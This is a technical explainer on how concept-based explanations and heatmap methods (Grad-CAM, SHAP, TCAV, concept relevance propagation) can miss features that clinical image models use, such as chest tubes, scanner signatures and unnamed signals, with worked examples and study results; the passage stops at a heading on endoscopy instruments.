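# Concept-based explanations in clinical imaging AI and the features they leave out

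## Clinical image models, their explanations and the words clinicians use

A clinical image model is a program that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, a CT scan, a pathology slide or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for a diagnosis. Most current models are deep neural networks, which developers fit to thousands of labeled images instead of programming by hand. A fitted network consists of a very large number of weights, which don't explain its scores. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain a model's scores after training, or to design models that provide explanations themselves. Some of its methods mark the part of the image that influenced the score. Others describe the model's behavior in terms clinicians already use, such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) or "atypical pigment network" (an uneven brown mesh in a mole).

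Explanations that use clinicians' own terms are appealing because clinicians can check them against the image. But a model can also respond to features that the explanation has no term for, such as the make of the scanner, a ruler beside a mole, or a pixel pattern that no one has noticed.

### From pixels to a score

A grayscale X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels enters the network as a list of 102,400 brightness values. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list of numbers on. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe the usual arrangement. A long "backbone" of layers ends in the penultimate layer, and a single prediction layer turns that layer's values into a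 score. Write h(x) for the penultimate values of an image x, typically several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The last step is then

score(x) = σ(w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₘhₘ(x) + b)

where the w's are weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One backbone can serve many diagnoses. The chest X-ray models that Glocker and colleagues examined score 14 conditions from one shared h(x), each condition with its own weights.

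To set the weights, the training software repeatedly runs labeled images through the network, compares each score with the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The error depends only on scores and labels. It has no term for an effusion or the margin of a nodule, so training does not push any particular entry, such as h₁₇, to represent one. Applying any invertible linear transformation to h(x) and the compensating transformation to the weights leaves every score unchanged. The error is therefore no lower when one entry tracks effusion than when that information is spread across 600 entries. Glocker and colleagues write that the penultimate features "do not carry semantic information". The features may well contain medical content, but it is unlabeled and not tied to particular entries.

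Developers usually judge the scores by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Ten images of each kind make 100 pairs, and if the diseased image scores higher in 93 of them, the AUROC is 0.93. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images, and it is 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect separation. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, warn that such metrics count correct predictions but don't show whether the reasons for them are clinically valid.

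A model can base its prediction on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, and may stop predicting it elsewhere. If a hospital uses a portable machine to X-ray its sickest patients in bed, the look of a portable film predicts pneumonia while that practice continues. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, note that shortcuts are also called spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans" behavior (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues). They trace shortcuts to acquisition protocols, scanner artifacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflow.

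In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a non-medical toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The pictures could be separated by shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. New test pictures with the old layout would not have revealed this, and nothing in the training data indicated that people had shape in mind.

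### Vocabularies made for people

Clinicians have long reduced images to a few terms. A clinical vocabulary is the set of terms that clinicians in a specialty use for what they see, and several specialties have turned theirs into formal lists with rules.

Breast radiologists take their terms from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. A radiologist who finds a mass on a mammogram chooses from fixed options to describe its shape (such as "lobulated") and margin (such as "indistinct"), then ends the report with an assessment category and a recommendation. According to the American College of Radiology's *BI-RADS®* page, the system lets radiologists "communicate results to the referring physician clearly and consistently" and supports audits of how their readings turned out.

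The latest revision shows how much the convenience of human readers shapes such a list. According to its change notes, the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) folds "popcorn-like" calcifications into "coarse", partly because radiology is moving away from food words, and does the same with "dystrophic" ones to simplify reporting. It drops "punctate" because measuring single specks of around half a millimeter is impractical. These changes are sensible for people who write and read reports, but the calcifications look the same as before, and a model fitted to mammograms can still respond differently to kinds that now share a name.

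Dermatologists examine moles through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier, and one of the lists they use to assess them is the seven-point checklist. De Rosa, Russo and colleagues explain the scoring in *Seven Point Checklist*. An atypical pigment network, a blue-white veil and an atypical vascular pattern score two points each. Irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular blotches and regression structures (scar-like or peppered areas) score one each, and a total of three or more makes the lesion suspicious. One of their example lesions scored four points for an atypical network, brown-black blotches and an area of regression, and examination under a microscope showed that it was a melanoma.

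Argenziano, Fabbrocini and colleagues (1998), in *Epiluminescence microscopy for the diagnosis of doubtful melanocytic skin lesions*, devised the checklist as a simplified method that less experienced observers could learn easily, and compared it with full pattern analysis, which draws on more features. The checklist caught 95% of melanomas and correctly cleared 75% of the other lesions, while pattern analysis caught 91% and cleared 90%. Part of that difference may come from where each method sets its threshold for suspicion, and part presumably comes from information that the checklist's seven items leave out.

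Pathologists grade invasive breast cancer by the Nottingham method. They examine the tumor under a microscope and score three properties from 1 to 3: how far the cells still form tubules, how abnormal the nuclei look, and how many cells are dividing. The total determines the grade, and *Assessing Agreement between Multiple Raters with Missing Rating Information* lists the bands as 3–5 for grade 1, 6–7 for grade 2 and 8–9 for grade 3. A tumor with scores of 3, 2 and 1 and one with scores of 1, 2 and 3 both total 6, so both are grade 2, although they differ in tubule formation and cell division. Ellis, Rakha and colleagues (2022), in *An international unified approach to reporting and grading invasive breast cancer*, say that standard reporting of this sort helps doctors choose treatment, lets screening programs monitor themselves and makes cancer registries comparable. They also concede that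 pathologists "differ markedly" in how they grade nuclei, even with the rules in front of them.

Lists of clinical terms such as BI-RADS exist so that one person can describe an image and another can decide what to do next. This purpose favors a small number of terms that people can learn and apply consistently. A developer who explains a model in BI-RADS terms is using them for a different purpose. They weren't designed to describe everything in an image, let alone everything a network could extract from one.

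### Where and what

The two main families of explanation provide different information. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is an overlay that scores each pixel or region by its estimated influence on the output. If there is a bright patch over the base of the left lung, a radiologist can see where the influence came from, but not whether it came from the fluid or from the tip of a tube lying in the fluid.

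Concept-based methods identify what in an image affected a model's score. For example, a method might show that pleural effusion raised the score and an enlarged heart did not. A concept is any property of an image that a person can name, such as "pleural effusion" or "ruler in the picture". The concept set is the collection of concepts that a method receives or builds, and in clinical work it is usually selected from a clinical vocabulary.

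Methods also differ in when the explanation is added. Post-hoc methods explain a finished model. They include most attribution maps and TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). In TCAV, an analyst supplies example images of a concept, and the method measures how sensitive the model's output is to that concept. Ante-hoc methods build the explanation into the model. The main example is the concept bottleneck model, which scores named concepts and then computes its diagnosis from those scores. The distinction is not strict, since *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a way to fit a bottleneck onto a network that someone else has already trained.

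Kim and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods are practical because rebuilding a model that already performs well takes substantial resources. Durak and colleagues observe that these methods dominate in clinics for much the same reason, since many deployed tools are complex black boxes. They still see a strong case for an interpretable model wherever one performs comparably.

Durak and colleagues also distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it fits what a clinician would expect, and faithful if it reflects the computation the model performed. A heatmap on the lesion may be plausible even if the model did not rely on the lesion. A heatmap on the hospital's label in the corner of the image may seem implausible but correctly show that the model relied on the label, which is a fault in the model rather than the heatmap. The distinction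 matters more for concept explanations, because a concept set drawn from a clinical vocabulary contains only words that clinicians accept. The resulting explanations will almost always seem plausible, so their plausibility is weak evidence that they are faithful.

### What an explanation can leave out

Kim and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of two spaces, one spanned by pixels and internal values, which contains the model's state, and another that contains human concepts. They treat an interpretation as a function from the first space to the second, and acknowledge that it may fail to explain some aspects of the model's state.

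In the notation above, the output depends on h(x), while the explanation reports a list of concept values c(x). Anything in h(x) that affects the output and has no counterpart in c(x) goes unreported. Take an invented model for pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest tube, and on an X-ray the edge of the collapsed lung shows as a thin pleural line. Suppose the model computes

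score = σ(−2 + 2·(pleural line) + 3·(chest tube))

with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and suppose the concept set contains the pleural line but no tube. Two patients have no visible line. One of them has a tube, because the treatment has already worked. The scores are 0.12 and 0.73, and the explanation for both reads "pleural line: absent". Identical concept values with different scores are the mark of a missing concept, meaning a feature that changes the output but has no entry in the set. (They can also arise when the concept values are too coarse, as when a small and a large effusion both count as "present".)

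A concept bottleneck model's explanation can also leave out features the model uses. The diagnosis is computed from the concept scores c(x) alone, but training does not guarantee that each score contains only information about the concept it is named after.

Missing concepts come in three kinds, which need different remedies. The chest tube is an omitted finding. Radiologists have a word for it and mention it in reports, but whoever assembled the concept set left it out, so adding it to the set would fix the problem.

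Scanner type is a nonmedical feature. It is easy to name and often appears in hospital records, but it does not describe the patient's body, and lists of clinical findings do not include it. Surgical ink on the skin and the letter that marks left or right on an X-ray are similar. Adding more medical terms does not capture these features, so someone has to think of each one and add a nonmedical term for it.

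The hardest kind is the unnamed signal, a pattern that affects the output but that no one can yet describe. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) makes the same distinction between visible artifacts and subtle cues that are not obvious to humans. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat such signals as the normal case. They assume that machines form concepts that humans lack, and they propose coining new words for them. They consider the objection that existing language suffices because people can always describe a new thing at greater length. They grant that any concept may be describable, though perhaps only in a long and cumbersome way, but reply that without a short word people can neither communicate about the concept easily nor combine it with others. For a clinician, the dispute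 matters less than it might seem, because a signal cannot appear in a concept set until somebody has described it, at whatever length.

A concept missing from an explanation may be legitimate evidence of disease rather than a shortcut. De Rosa and colleagues report that about 10% of melanomas show no clear-cut malignant features at the first examination. A model that picked up some of these from an unnamed signal would be detecting real disease, but its explanation in checklist terms would still be incomplete. It is very hard to judge whether a feature is legitimate evidence without knowing whether the explanation leaves it out.

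### Encoding and use

A model encodes a feature if someone can read it from the model's internal values. The model uses the feature if changing it changes the output. Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe. They freeze the backbone, replace the prediction layer with a new one trained on h(x) to predict the feature, and report the new layer's AUROC. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* applies this procedure to patients' age, sex and race.

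A high AUROC from a probe does not show that the model uses the probed information to predict disease. Suppose h(x) has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and the disease score depends only on their sum. If moving a patient from scanner A to scanner B raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1, a probe can identify the scanner from the difference, h₁ − h₂, perhaps perfectly, but the sum and the disease score stay the same. Glocker and colleagues make this argument with colored shapes and conclude that such a model is potentially safe, even though both tasks draw on exactly the same features. They would avoid the case where the two tasks are so correlated that solving one also solves the other.

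Networks pick up information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still identify tense from the models' internal values with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of that accuracy came from pretrained word representations, and most medical image models also start from a network trained on something else.

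Showing that a model uses a property requires an intervention. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarizes 2021 work in which Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a model's internal values and measured how its behavior changed. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. For a chest tube, the equivalent is to erase the tube from the image and run the model again. This is much harder for an unnamed signal, since nobody knows what to erase.

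By definition, a feature can be a missing concept only if the model uses it. A scanner signature that is encoded in h(x) but doesn't affect the score is therefore not a missing concept, though it could become one if someone retrains the prediction layer on new data.

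## Attribution maps: what a heatmap shows and what it cannot name

A concept set contains only the features that someone thought to include. Attribution maps need no such list, so they should highlight a chest tube or a hospital's label even if no one has named it. They could therefore help reveal missing concepts, but how well they do this depends on what the methods compute. Two of the best-known methods are Grad-CAM and SHAP.

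### Grad-CAM step by step

Many clinical image models are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each layer produces a stack of grids, called channels, that each record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the channels of the last convolutional layer, because the layers after it usually discard position. Below, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of channel k in row i and column j, and yᶜ is the network's raw score for diagnosis c.

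The method first computes the gradient ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, which is how fast the score would rise if that single value rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all Z positions in the grid, so that each channel gets one weight:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Finally it multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together position by position, and replaces negative totals with zero:

mapᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

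Software stretches this small grid to the size of the image and colors it.

An invented network has two channels on a two-by-two grid. Channel 1 has 0, 0 in the top row and 4, 1 in the bottom row, with a weight of 0.5. Channel 2 has 3, 0 in the top row and 1, 0 in the bottom row, with a weight of −0.5. The weighted sums are −1.5 and 0 in the top row, and 1.5 and 0.5 in the bottom row. After the last step, the top row is 0, 0, and the heat is strongest at the bottom left. The top left, where channel 2 lowered the score, looks the same as the top right, where neither channel was active.

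Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because the regions with those totals probably belong to other categories, and their maps located objects better without them. They also describe a variant that reverses the gradients to show the regions that count against a category. The standard map, however, does not show features that make a model less likely to report disease.

The grid is also coarse. It measured 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, so each cell would be about 23 pixels wide when the grid is stretched over a 320-pixel X-ray. More importantly, adding up the channels hides which ones contributed to each cell. If one channel responds to fluid and another to the tip of a tube, the map merges them into a single number per cell.

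If a network averages each final channel over the grid and passes the averages straight to the prediction layer, the Grad-CAM map before the last step divides the raw score exactly among the positions, apart from a constant. In other networks the division is approximate. To test the approximation, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 everyday photographs, measured how much the score changed, and compared the changes with the map. The rank correlation was 0.254, which is weak, though higher than the 0.168 for an older method, Guided Backpropagation.

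### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. For an image, the players are usually superpixels, which are small patches of neighboring pixels. A patch's share is the average change in the output when that patch becomes visible, taken over every order in which the patches could appear:

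φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of patches, S runs over every subset of the other patches, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the patches in S are visible.

Suppose an X-ray has two patches, and the model's output is 0.10 with both hidden, 0.30 with only patch A visible, 0.20 with only patch B visible, and 0.80 with both visible. Patch A adds 0.20 if it is revealed first and 0.60 if it is revealed second, so its share is the average, 0.40. Patch B's share, calculated the same way, is 0.30. The baseline of 0.10 and the two shares add up to 0.80, the model's output with both patches visible.

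Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP's method is the only additive way to divide a model's output among its features that meets three conditions. The shares and the baseline must add up to the output, an absent feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. SHAP also keeps negative shares, which Grad-CAM discards.

The guarantee covers the exact values, which are rarely practical to compute. Fifty patches have about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, so software samples a small fraction of them. A network also can't accept an image with missing patches, so the software has to fill hidden patches with black, a blur or invented tissue, and the shares depend partly on that choice.

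### On the clinician's screen

A radiologist typically sees the map as a translucent layer of color over the X-ray, with red marking the strongest influence. What gets colored depends on the display rule as well as the method. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* covers tuberculosis screening of immigrants and refugees bound for the United States. It prints Grad-CAM overlays beside overlays from another method, XRAI, and colors only the XRAI regions at or above the 70th percentile of strength. A percentile cutoff leaves something colored on every image, even if no region mattered much. The two methods mostly highlighted similar regions of the same X-ray, but the highlighted areas sometimes differed in extent and intensity.

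*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) explains that a digitized pathology slide often exceeds a billion pixels, so most models process it in patches and combine the results. An overlay built from patch scores colors whole patches, each of which may hold many cells. In dermatology, the pigment network, veil and streaks of the seven-point checklist can all lie within the same few millimeters of a mole, so heat over the mole doesn't separate them.

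A box or outline on the screen may be the output of a detection model trained on radiologists' outlines, rather than an attribution map. The box marks where the model predicts disease, but it doesn't explain what led to that prediction. A model that outputs only a score provides neither a location nor an explanation.

### Three things a map leaves open

A heatmap does not name the feature the model responded to. Fayaz, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, separate the map a method generates from its interpretation, the meaning a clinician gives it. The clinician supplies the name and will probably choose a clinical term, reading heat over fluid as "effusion" even if the model responded to something else there.

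Signals that are spread across the whole image are also hard to see on a map. Suppose a scanner's faint noise pattern raises a model's output by 0.50 and a small nodule raises it by 0.20. SHAP divides the image into 50 patches, all of which carry the noise equally. Each patch receives 0.01 for the noise, and the patch with the nodule receives 0.21 in total. The map shows one bright spot on a nearly blank background, although the noise contributed more than twice as much as the nodule. The shares are correct, but a clinician looking at the colors would not see that the noise adds up to 0.50.

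The third gap is that a heatmap can highlight the right region without showing which property of it the model uses. To diagnose glaucoma, ophthalmologists look at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare its central hollow, the cup, with the whole disc. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, trained models on a set of 1,345 eye photographs, and SHAP highlighted the disc. They then took a model they had trained on images cropped to the disc and enlarged the visible area in only the healthy or only the glaucomatous images. The AUROC rose from 0.78 to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. The model was evidently sensitive to size, but heat on the disc cannot show whether a model uses the cup or the size.

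### Whether the map depends on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map changes when the model does. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them, which leaves it no better than chance on new images. If a method produces much the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't be explaining how images relate to diagnoses.

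Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed, and the same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's output by Grad-CAM's. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't depend on any model. Integrated Gradients, which multiplies accumulated gradients by the input, gave a mixed result. The signs of its values were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird in the photograph stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The multiplication copies the picture's structure into the map, so a person could easily mistake a randomized network's map for a trained network's.

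*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome of the 2018 tests depends on the images and the task. In its experiments, each picture contained two objects. One model learned to identify the first and another learned to identify the second, so a good map should highlight different objects for the two models. Guided Backpropagation also passed on tasks of this kind. A failure in the 2018 tests is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed, because a trained model and an edge detector may both pick out the object in a picture that contains only one.

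Passing the weight-randomization test also shows little. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which builds patch-level explanations into a newer type of network, reports that its maps change when the weights are randomized, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test shows only that the maps depend on the weights. A map could change completely with the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

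### Whether the map lands on the disease

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps highlight the same regions that radiologists mark. They applied seven methods to models for ten findings, using chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and a separate group outlined the findings again to show how well radiologists agree with one another. The researchers measured overlap with the reference outlines and the hit rate, which is how often the hottest pixel, or the point a radiologist chose, fell inside the reference outline. They counted only images in which the model had correctly detected the finding.

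Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. In the July 2022 version of the study, its overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' on average, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76.2% worse. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the second group of radiologists' on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material).

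These numbers measure plausibility. If a model detects effusions by their side effects elsewhere in the image, a faithful map will miss the fluid and score badly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the map was at fault. Poor detection does not easily explain the result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The models recognized them with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the hottest pixel fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The models may have inferred the devices from something else in the image, or the map's grid may be too coarse to trace a thin tube.

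### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the test closest to the problem of missing concepts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. To know in advance what an explanation should reveal, they planted a shortcut in the training images of one class, which was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as reliant on the shortcut if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened at most 10% of the time.

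They tested four gradient methods, but not Grad-CAM itself. The table shows how closely the maps for tagged hand X-rays matched an ideal map that marks only the tag. They measured the match with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, and counted 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
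| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The results in the first column favor heatmaps, but the second column shows that the maps also marked the tag when it had no effect on the prediction. A radiologist who saw heat on a hospital tag therefore could not safely conclude that the model used it. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the model depended on the blur.

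To imitate users who don't know what to look for, the researchers compared the two models' maps on X-rays without tags. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. The lower figures could also be read as showing that the maps did differ, since they are weak similarity on the study's own scale. But a hospital normally has only one model and no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

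Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked how strongly they would recommend the dog-breed model on a scale from 1 to 5. People who were not warned about shortcuts gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 if they saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 if they saw only its predictions. The maps made people more doubtful but did not make them reject the model. The median stayed at 3 when people who saw the maps were also warned about shortcuts. It fell to 2 only among people who received the warning and saw results from TCAV, in which the planted signal was one of the named concepts tested.

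Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more than people can see. Using pictures of simple shapes, they trained 100 models that relied on each planted signal and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the model relied on the signal. When the signal was noise spread over every pixel, the classifier was right 98.7% of the time on one set of pictures and 71.7% on another. It often succeeded on images that did not contain the signal, where a person would see nothing unusual.

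So a signal without a location can still leave traces in a map. But the classifier learned to detect these traces from dozens of models that relied on the same known signal, and nobody can assemble such a collection for a shortcut they haven't thought of.

### X-rays without lungs

Sourget and colleagues removed the clinically relevant region from images and measured how well models did without it, rather than looking at where a heatmap highlights. Others had earlier done the same with moles and optic discs. Sourget's team used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and studied five conditions. They trained separate models on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out, and on images with only the lungs. Because a blacked-out lung still shows its outline, they also made versions with a rectangle around the lungs removed or kept.

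For pleural effusion, every version reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93 on test images masked in the same way. With the whole rectangle removed, the lowest AUROC among the five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the margins of the image held considerably more predictive information than those three variables. Models trained on full images also did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs remained. With only the lungs, their scores for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis were near chance or below it.

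Part of this has innocent explanations. Precise lung masks leave the heart in view and may leave some fluid at the edge of the lung, and a network may handle cut-out images badly because it was never trained on them. To find out how much legitimate evidence remained, the researchers showed masked images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. In images without lungs, the resident found two of 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. The test was small and had a single reader, but it makes it unlikely that the models relied mainly on ordinary signs of disease. When the models trained without lungs were tested on full X-rays from another collection, their AUROCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.63, as expected if they had learned patterns specific to PadChest.

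The team then applied SHAP, with 1,000 evaluations per image. In some X-rays, it highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart. In images without lungs, it highlighted areas at the edge of the picture, far from the heart, for no reason the researchers could see. These areas probably showed the location of a missing concept, but the researchers could not tell what it was. They add that SHAP explains one image at a time and may miss shortcuts that affect a whole image, such as scanner noise.

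### What maps do catch

Borra and colleagues argue that explanations let physicians detect a model's reliance on artifacts or institutional biases. The evidence supports them for compact, recognizable objects such as the pacemaker. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a model to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. Its accuracy on new pictures was only 82%, and the Grad-CAM maps showed heat on faces and hair. The maps marked only locations, but a person could guess from them that the model was relying on gender and test that guess against the data. When the researchers checked the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the totals the same, and accuracy rose to 90%.

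Grad-CAM also takes little compute, only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it needs no retraining or hand-drawn outlines. This makes it practical to review many images. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from a chest X-ray model and saw artifact-driven attention in 9.0% of them. All 100 came from correct predictions, so accuracy figures alone would not have singled out those nine. The same clinicians rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average, but that rating does not cover signals too faint or diffuse for them to notice.

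Someone who already suspects a shortcut can use the procedure from the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which is to take images that contain the suspected object and compute maps for the diagnosis it would favor. Given the false alarms in the table above, it makes sense to then erase the object and run the model again.

Some developers now try to make the location trustworthy by design. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a chest X-ray model that scores patches of the image separately and then combines the scores, so each patch's contribution is known from the calculation and doesn't have to be estimated afterward. The developers trained the model on 223,414 CheXpert images and compared its maps with those from Grad-CAM and two related methods, using the outlines from the Saporta benchmark. The design removes doubt about whether the map matches the computation. But a patch that holds both fluid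 and a tube still gets a single score for each diagnosis, and a scanner's noise pattern would still add a little to every patch's score.

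## Concept tests and concept bottleneck models

When fluid and a tube lie in the same patch of an X-ray, an explanation that gives only a location can't distinguish them. Concept methods use named concepts instead. An analyst can test how sensitive a trained network is to a concept such as "chest tube", or a developer can build a model that computes its diagnosis from scores for such concepts.

### TCAV step by step

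In TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced, an analyst defines a concept with example images. For "chest tube", these would be a set of X-rays that show a tube and a set of random X-rays. The software runs both sets through the network and records the values in one chosen layer. It then fits a linear classifier, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of values. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the tube images.

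Next, the software takes images of one diagnosis, say pneumothorax. For each image it computes how fast the network's raw pneumothorax score would rise if the layer's values moved slightly in the direction v:

S(x) = ∇y(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the list of the layer's values for image x, y is the raw score, and ∇y is the list of gradients of y with respect to each of those values. The TCAV score is the share of pneumothorax images for which S(x) is above zero.

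Suppose a layer has only two values and v is (0.6, 0.8). Four pneumothorax X-rays have gradients of (2, −1), (0.5, 1), (−1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.1). Their values of S are 0.4, 1.1, −0.2 and 0.14, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score measures how consistently the concept pushes the output up, regardless of the size of the effect, so the last image counts as much as the second even though its sensitivity is only about an eighth as large.

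Any two sets of images produce a vector, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. If it doesn't, they discard the result. In one network, this check removed a high score for "dotted" as a concept behind "zebra".

The choice of layer also matters. At the penultimate layer, the raw score is a weighted sum of the layer's values, so its gradient is the same list of weights for every image. S is therefore the same for every image, and a single run can only return a TCAV score of 0 or 1.

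An analyst can test a concept that wasn't used in training, and 30 pictures from a search engine were enough for some everyday concepts. But the concept's vector picks up anything that separates the pictures with the concept from those without it. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. If most of the X-rays with chest tubes came from a portable machine, the "chest tube" vector would partly represent the use of that machine.

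### Captions and diabetic eyes

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on a problem with a known answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on a set with a different share of wrong captions. To find out whether a network relied on the caption or the picture, they tested it on photographs without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. The researchers also showed attribution maps from two of the networks to 50 people, who correctly identified whether the caption or the picture was more important only 52% of the time; guessing would give 50%.

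The medical example in the TCAV paper was a model that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade it by findings such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the findings that doctors associate with that grade and a low score to one that they don't. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade. This was a plausible reason for a known error, since the model often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted to reduce the importance of that finding in the model's grade 1 predictions.

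That result is useful, but the concepts came from the doctors' own grading criteria, so the test could not have revealed whether the model relied on the make of the camera. TCAV measures a model's sensitivity only to concepts that someone thought to test. Its scores also don't add up to the model's output, so several high scores don't show how much of the output remains unexplained.

### Concept relevance propagation

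Concept relevance propagation (CRP) doesn't need a list of concepts. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues built it on an older heatmap method. That method divides the output score among the values in the layer before it, then divides each share among the values in the layer before that, until it reaches the pixels. CRP blocks all but one channel partway back, which produces a separate heatmap for that channel. Adding up the heatmap's values gives the channel's contribution to the prediction.

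Channels are identified only by number, so the software helps people name each one by finding the reference images in which it contributed most to the output and showing only the relevant parts. In a photograph of a woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap marked mainly the head. The channel heatmaps separated a red spot, black eyes and several dotted or striped textures, of which the dotted texture contributed most. Achtibat and colleagues describe their names for the channels as subjective.

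CRP can therefore find a feature that nobody had listed if a single channel encodes it and someone recognizes it in the reference images. Training doesn't guarantee a single channel for each feature, since a network can spread one over many.

### Instruments in endoscopy images

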